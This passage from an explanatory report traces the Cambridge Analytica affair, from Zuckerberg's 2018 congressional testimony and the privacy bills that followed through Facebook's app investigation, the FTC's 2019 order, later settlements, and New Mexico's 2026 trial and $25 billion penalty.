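Blumenthal also submitted a letter from Sandy Parakilas, who had led the enforcement of Facebook's data policies for outside apps in 2011 and 2012. Parakilas could not recall a single audit of a developer's stored data during his sixteen months at the company. Grassley had asked earlier whether Facebook had ever required an audit to confirm that a developer had deleted improperly transferred data. According to iMore's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies before Senate*, an unofficial transcript, Zuckerberg said that it had but that he didn't have the number. Parakilas left years before Kogan's sale, so both statements may be true, but the number would have shown how rare such audits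 were.

Cory Booker pointed to the same weakness in Facebook's handling of housing advertisements. After ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude people from seeing these advertisements by race, Facebook had asked advertisers to certify that they were obeying the law. Booker compared this with the certifications from Cambridge Analytica and asked whether self-certification was the best safeguard. Zuckerberg said he was "not happy with where we are" and agreed that such advertisements needed more review.

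Near the end of the day, Kamala Harris returned to why Facebook had not told users in 2015. She listed questions that Zuckerberg had failed to answer over the previous four hours, including Blunt's and Wicker's, and then asked whether anyone at Facebook had discussed telling users and decided against it. Zuckerberg did not remember such a conversation and repeated his earlier explanation. Harris pressed him until he agreed that, as he understood it, the company had decided not to inform users because it believed the data was gone, though he did not say who had made that decision. His earlier answers had suggested that nobody had thought of telling them.

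### The second day

Each House member had a minute less than each senator, but House members had been able to watch the first hearing. Many demanded yes-or-no answers. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Zuckerberg to commit to changing all of Facebook's default settings so that it collected and used as little data as possible. Zuckerberg said the issue was too complex for a one-word answer, which disappointed Pallone.

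On the first day, Zuckerberg repeatedly told senators that users have "complete control" over their information. In practice, most people keep the default settings, so the company that chooses them makes most of the choices. Kogan and the scrapers had both benefited from users keeping the defaults.

Ben Ray Luján asked about data on people who had never joined Facebook, to whom Zuckerberg's claim that people controlled their data did not apply. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company collected some for security purposes, but said he was not familiar with the term "shadow profiles", which critics used for such records. Luján replied that these people had never agreed to any privacy policy, and that Facebook directed them to obtain their data by logging in to an account they did not have.

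Facebook collects this data partly through the Like buttons on other companies' websites, which tell its servers about each visit whether or not the visitor has a Facebook account. In its written replies to the Senate, Facebook said it does not build profiles of non-users. Luján's point holds even if that is true, because non-users have no account through which to inspect or delete their records.

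Luján also said outsiders had warned in 2013 and 2015 that the search feature could be used to harvest data in bulk. If so, Facebook had much longer to act than the two weeks Zuckerberg's written statement implied. Debbie Dingell, one of the last to speak, listed things Zuckerberg had been unable to tell Congress over the two days, including how many apps Facebook would have to audit.

The House questioned Zuckerberg more effectively about how Facebook collects data, and the Senate did so about Kogan and the consent order. The second day also had distractions, as several House Republicans spent much of their time on Facebook's treatment of Diamond and Silk, two pro-Trump video bloggers who accused the company of suppressing their posts. Political bias was a legitimate subject, but it was unrelated to Cambridge Analytica.

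### Did Congress understand Facebook?

The clips of Hatch and Schatz helped create a lasting view that Congress did not understand the company it was trying to regulate. The best evidence for this view is the members' mistakes about selling data. Understanding how Facebook makes money from data without selling it is basic to any privacy law, and some members still misunderstood this hours after Zuckerberg had explained it.

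Judging by the transcripts, the verdict does not fit Congress as a whole. At least seven senators brought up Facebook's 2011 settlement with the FTC, and Moran and Blumenthal used the consent order with some precision. Lindsey Graham and Durbin asked effective rhetorical questions. Graham asked which product a dissatisfied user could switch to, as a Ford owner can buy a Chevrolet, and Zuckerberg could not name one. Durbin asked Zuckerberg which hotel he had stayed in the night before, and Zuckerberg's refusal to say showed why privacy matters better than a definition would have.

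Members generally did better when they questioned Zuckerberg from a document than when they had to describe how data moves between systems. One common explanation is that Congress lacks technical staff. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed well over a hundred people to write technical studies for members. More expert help might have kept Fischer from citing 192 billion data points. It would probably have made less difference to the hearing overall, because the office wrote long reports and did not prepare members for cross-examination, and Blumenthal's staff found Kogan's terms without it.

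The time limits do more to explain why members followed up on so few good questions, though they do not excuse questions based on a false premise. Members also had too many subjects to cover. Besides Cambridge Analytica, they asked about Russian interference, violence in Myanmar, children's apps, opioids, monopoly and political bias. A few members with half an hour each, or a staff lawyer asking questions for all of them, could have taken Zuckerberg through the certifications one at a time and asked what Facebook knew when it accepted each one.

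### The bills that followed

Pallone had predicted the outcome in his opening statement. He described a cycle in which reporters expose a company, the company apologises, Congress holds a hearing, "and then nothing happens."

A Senate subcommittee held a further hearing, on Cambridge Analytica, on 19 June 2018, with Kogan among the witnesses. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners* (2025), appeared almost seven years later. The full committee held another hearing that September, on consumer privacy, and its record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025).

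Senators also brought bills to the April hearing, including the Honest Ads Act, sponsored by Amy Klobuchar, John McCain and Mark Warner. It would have applied the disclosure rules for political advertising on television and radio to the internet. Zuckerberg supported it and said Facebook was already putting its requirements into practice. He replied "I try not to come to D.C." when Tom Udall asked whether he would return to Washington to argue for it.

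Edward Markey introduced the CONSENT Act on the day of the Senate hearing. It would have required companies to get people's permission before reusing their data. Zuckerberg accepted the principle but said more than once that the details mattered. Blumenthal had a related bill, the MY DATA Act. Schatz asked about treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with a duty of trust to users like the one doctors and lawyers have to their patients and clients. He put the idea into a bill, the Data Care Act, in December 2018.

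All four bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019, and none appears to have become law by late 2026. The most serious attempt at a general privacy law came from the House committee that had questioned Zuckerberg. In July 2022 it approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Congress has passed narrower measures, including a 2024 law that bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. The states moved faster, beginning with California, which adopted a broad privacy law less than three months after the hearings.

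The 2022 vote suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle. By then the committee had agreed on a detailed text with support from both parties. The bill stalled mainly over whether it should override stronger state laws, such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue.

In May 2023 Blumenthal chaired a Senate hearing on artificial intelligence, with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as its main witness. Blumenthal told his colleagues that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to do better with AI before the dangers became real. He was referring to a decade of inaction, not only to April 2018. At the hearing that month, he had told Zuckerberg that without rules enforced from outside he had no assurance that "vague commitments are going to produce action." Altman, like Zuckerberg, told the senators that he welcomed regulation.

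## The app investigation and the court findings, 2018 to 2026

### What the written answers added

In June 2018, Facebook began sending Congress its answers to the questions for the record (Facebook, 2018). Many of the replies repeated the testimony in more careful language. When Thune asked for the number and a list of other offending apps Facebook had found, the company referred him to an earlier answer that named a handful of developers but listed no apps.

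Facebook made the biggest correction to the testimony on 29 June, in its answers to the House committee. Zuckerberg had told Congress in April that after the 2014 changes, apps like Kogan's could no longer request data about people's friends unless the friends had authorised the app too. Facebook now disclosed that it had given 61 companies, including Nike, AOL and the dating app Hinge, extra time to comply after the 2015 cut-off, in most cases less than six months.

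Facebook also named 52 companies, many of them makers of phones and other devices, that it had allowed to build their own versions of its features. The New York Times had reported early that month that some device makers could still obtain data about users' friends. Facebook replied that these companies were not outside developers because they worked on its behalf under contract. It had ended 38 of the partnerships by the time it answered the House.

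The extensions were probably ordinary commercial favours to companies that needed time to rewrite their software. The device partnerships undermine the testimony more, because some were still active in 2018 when Zuckerberg told senators that users had "complete control" over their information. David Cicilline, a Democrat in the House, said it looked as if Zuckerberg had lied to Congress. Zuckerberg's account of the cut-off was incomplete, but nothing in the answers shows that he had these partnerships in mind when he testified.

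In the answers, Facebook also set out its legal defence on the FTC consent order, saying it had given the commission extensive information about how apps received friends' data before the order became final in 2012. Facebook's argument was that the FTC had known about the friends permission and settled anyway, but the commission showed a year later that it disagreed.

### How the app investigation worked

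According to Facebook's answers, the app investigation had two phases. Staff first reviewed apps that could access large amounts of data before the 2014 changes and identified those that raised concerns. They then interviewed the developers of those apps and sent them detailed questions about the app and its data. They could also order an audit by an outside firm, with on-site inspections if necessary.

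Facebook explained more fully in September 2019 how it chose apps to investigate. It had first selected them by how many users they had and how much data they could reach, and later added signs that a developer might be breaking its rules. When an app looked suspicious, investigators looked into the developer's background and analysed how the app had behaved on Facebook. The law firm Gibson Dunn helped run the investigation.

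| Facebook's update | Apps investigated | Apps suspended |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Thousands | About 200 |
| August 2018 | Thousands | More than 400 |
| September 2019 | Millions | Tens of thousands, linked to about 400 developers |

The first 200 suspensions involved very few developers: Kogan; AggregateIQ, a firm affiliated with Cambridge Analytica; the data company Cube You; the Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge; and myPersonality, a research quiz. Facebook told senators that many of the suspended apps seemed to be tests that had never been released. It had also suspended 14 newer apps linked to AggregateIQ, which about a thousand people in total had installed.

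In August 2018 Facebook banned the quiz app myPersonality, which had refused an audit and shared data with researchers and companies under weak safeguards. Facebook said it would notify the roughly four million people who had used the app.

Facebook suspended apps while it was still investigating them, and by 2019 it was also suspending apps whose developers had not answered its questions, so a suspension did not establish misuse. Court papers that became public in Massachusetts on the day of the September update put the number of suspended apps at 69,000. Most of their developers had failed to cooperate, and Facebook had flagged about 10,000 of the apps for possible misuse of data. Some developers may have ignored the questions because they had abandoned their apps years before, and others because they had something to hide.

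The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much data developers had misused. They also don't show that the remaining apps were harmless, because Facebook could see what data an app had requested but not what the developer later did with it. The certifications had been unreliable for the same reason. Facebook said in September 2019 that it had confirmed no misuse beyond the cases it had already made public, but for most apps that may only mean that nobody could tell whether the data had been misused.

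### The internal record

Facebook fought to keep an internal report on the investigation sealed, but it became public through the users' lawsuit against the company. Kint, a longtime critic of Facebook, writes that the report showed tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had been able to get user data.

In February 2023 Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Zuckerberg about the documents. They cited nearly 90,000 developers in China, where Facebook had never been allowed to operate, and more than 42,000 in Russia. They asked what data these developers could have accessed and whether foreign intelligence services might have used it. Meta replied that the documents described an old version of its platform, which it had since restricted.

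By September 2018, Facebook had internal figures on developers in what it called high-risk countries, but its public updates gave only totals of apps. Congress and users could not have learned from those updates that developers in such countries were a particular worry. A developer's location is a reason to investigate but isn't evidence of spying, and many of these developers were probably making games.

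The users' lawyers had other trouble obtaining evidence. In 2023, the judge sanctioned both Facebook and Gibson Dunn for what he called a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the plaintiffs, as Kint recounts.

### The FTC's 2019 order and the settlements

On 24 July 2019, the same day as the SEC settlement, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 consent order. The commission alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over the data apps could collect about them through their friends. It also alleged that Facebook had let dozens of developers keep collecting friends' data under private arrangements, in some cases until June 2018.

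The settlement added duties that were to last 20 years:

- Facebook's board had to set up an independent privacy committee.
- Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers had to certify regularly that the company was complying, with personal penalties for a false statement.
- Facebook had to review new products for privacy risks and tell the FTC about incidents affecting 500 or more users.
- Developers had to certify each year why they needed people's data, and Facebook had to cut off those who did not.

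The last duty relied on developers' signatures again, but this time the order also required Facebook to check on them.

The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two. Its two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, objected that it did not change Facebook's business model and released its executives from liability without a proper account of what they had done. Slaughter would have sued Facebook and Zuckerberg. The Republican majority answered that the penalty was almost 20 times the largest earlier penalty for privacy or data security, and that the FTC would probably have won less after years of litigation.

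The FTC majority had a good case on the size of the penalty, which was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, but a weaker one on individual responsibility. Facebook's shareholders later alleged that the directors had agreed to pay the FTC billions more to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Their suit ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether this was true.

Other claims also ended in settlements, and Kint gives the amounts. Meta agreed to pay $725 million to users who sued over the sharing of their information with third parties. The shareholders' suit against the directors settled for $190 million after the first day of trial in July 2025. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 46 states and two territories $459 million over Cambridge Analytica, as part of a much larger settlement about harm to children.

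In return, those states gave up future Cambridge Analytica claims, even ones based on facts they did not yet know. New Mexico and Florida did not join the deal, and New Mexico went to trial the next month.

### The trial in Santa Fe

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 under its Unfair Practices Act, which bans misleading statements to consumers. The trial opened on 8 September 2026 and lasted a little over two weeks. The state argued that Facebook had deceived the public about privacy, and also about hate speech, misinformation and whether its rules applied equally to everyone.

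Several witnesses criticized the app investigation. A technology expert said that developers had "rampantly" farmed user data and that Facebook had closed its inquiries into dubious developers without acting, according to Law360's *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*. A former employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened the investigation, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*.

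The jury also heard about criticism from Gibson Dunn and from Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer. A Meta vice president replied that, "with all due respect", they had not understood how the company handled data, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*. That may be true of technical details, since lawyers and senior managers don't necessarily know what a particular API returns. But the defence is awkward, because if a law firm that had worked on the investigation and the company's second most senior executive did not understand how Facebook handled data, it is hard to see how users could have.

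Zuckerberg appeared only in a recorded deposition. The state's lawyer, Randi McGinn, questioned him mostly about content moderation, including a list of prominent accounts that received extra checks before Facebook removed their posts. She asked Sandberg about the app investigation instead, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*.

In his closing argument, Meta's lawyer Dane Butswinkas said that Facebook had investigated suspicious apps and had greatly improved its safeguards since the state sued. He said that New Mexico had found only two breaches in five years of work on the case, and that jurors had heard of only one other incident like Cambridge Analytica, according to ABC News' *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* (2026).

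This was Meta's best argument, but it would carry more weight if the app investigation had been thorough. The state relied largely on Facebook to gather the evidence. If managers cut the investigation short, it would probably have confirmed few breaches even if many more had occurred. The argument also answered only part of the charge. Facebook had promised to investigate, ban offenders and tell everyone affected, and it could have broken those promises even if few other developers had done what Kogan did.

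### What the jury found

On 25 September the jury found 26 of 29 statements willfully deceptive. Nine of them concerned the response to Cambridge Analytica. It also found an unconscionable practice in each of the five subjects of the case, meaning that Facebook had taken grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge.

Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, listed the five subjects:

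- users' control of their data
- the investigation promised after Cambridge Analytica
- misinformation
- hate speech
- equal enforcement of Facebook's rules

The first two are about privacy and the other three are about content. Facebook lost on all five, but according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026), jurors decided that the state had not proved its case on statements about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

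The jury based the number of violations on each statement's potential audience. It counted 2,100,000 violations, roughly the population of New Mexico, for each of 11 statements that appeared in major news outlets. For each of 15 statements that Facebook made through its own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020.

11 × 2,100,000 + 15 × 1,386,648 = 23,100,000 + 20,799,720 = 43,899,720

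The Cambridge Analytica response accounted for more than 18.1 million of these violations, about 41 percent and the largest share of any subject. Its nine statements could produce that figure only if eight had appeared in news outlets and one on a company channel. The response's share was therefore so large partly because Facebook had made its promises to the press. The other 17 statements, on users' control of their data and on content, produced about 25.7 million violations.

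The findings on the promised investigation are the easiest to assess, because Facebook had said what it would do. The findings on control of data are more mixed. Hendricks writes that the jury also rejected Zuckerberg's 2010 statement that Facebook would never sell users' information. Meta still says it does not sell data, which is literally correct about its advertising business, but the jury evidently thought the 2010 statement misled people.

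The jury probably did not find that Zuckerberg had misled Congress. Hendrix, describing the verdict form, divides the 26 statements into those in news outlets and those on company channels, such as Facebook's newsroom, executives' posts, earnings calls and a developer conference. Congressional testimony is not on that list, although a news report could have included something said at a hearing. Zuckerberg had, however, described the app investigation to both chambers in much the same terms as the public promises that the jury found deceptive.

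### The $25 billion penalty

The jury decided only liability and the number of violations, and left the size of the penalty to Judge Francis Mathew. The law allowed up to $5,000 per violation. New Mexico asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

On 21 October Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He first calculated a maximum of $219,498,600,000, which he considered justified under state law, and then reduced it, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). The final penalty is about $570 per violation and five times the FTC's penalty. If the same rate applied to every statement, the Cambridge Analytica response would account for just over $10 billion.

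Mathew found that the deception was intentional. He wrote, "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). He described Facebook's misleading claims as "systematically broadcast" (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes other parts of the order. Mathew found that Facebook continued to make promises that its own employees had warned it could not keep. He quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it."

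Mathew found that Facebook had notified users about only two of thousands of apps, presumably Kogan's app and myPersonality, although apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. This is the most damaging finding about Facebook's response, because Zuckerberg had promised in March 2018 to tell everyone affected. The lack of notice to users had also been the main complaint about how Facebook handled Kogan's sale in 2015.

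Meta mainly objects that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The company also argues that the penalty violates constitutional rights to due process and protection from excessive fines, and that the law does not cover residents who were not using Facebook. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Meta warned in a filing before the ruling that a fine as large as the state wanted would make businesses "flee New Mexico in droves", as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026).

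Lawyers outside the case, cited in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), also see the count of violations as the weak point. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the penalty was most vulnerable on whether a violation counts without proof that a particular person saw the statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University thought there was "a lot of duplicative counting" and asked how often one company could dupe the same person. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law cautioned that the size of the penalty would not be enough to overturn it.

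The maximum penalty depends far more on the method of counting than on the rate. By using a figure of 2.1 million, the jury counted every resident, including infants, as someone Facebook might have deceived, and it counted each of them 11 times. If a court counted each Facebook user in the state only once, the maximum would fall to $6.9 billion. If it counted each of the 26 statements once, the maximum would be $130,000, too little to deter a company with annual revenue of more than $200 billion. An appeal court could well reject the jury's multiplication and still uphold its finding that the statements were deceptive.

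Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal. On 22 October, Knauth and Novak Jones reported that the company was expected to challenge both the verdict and the penalty. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, thought an appeal could take three or four years. Interest accrues at 15 percent a year, about $10.3 million a day, until Meta pays. Mathew has yet to decide whether to order changes at the company, such as the independent monitor the state wants.
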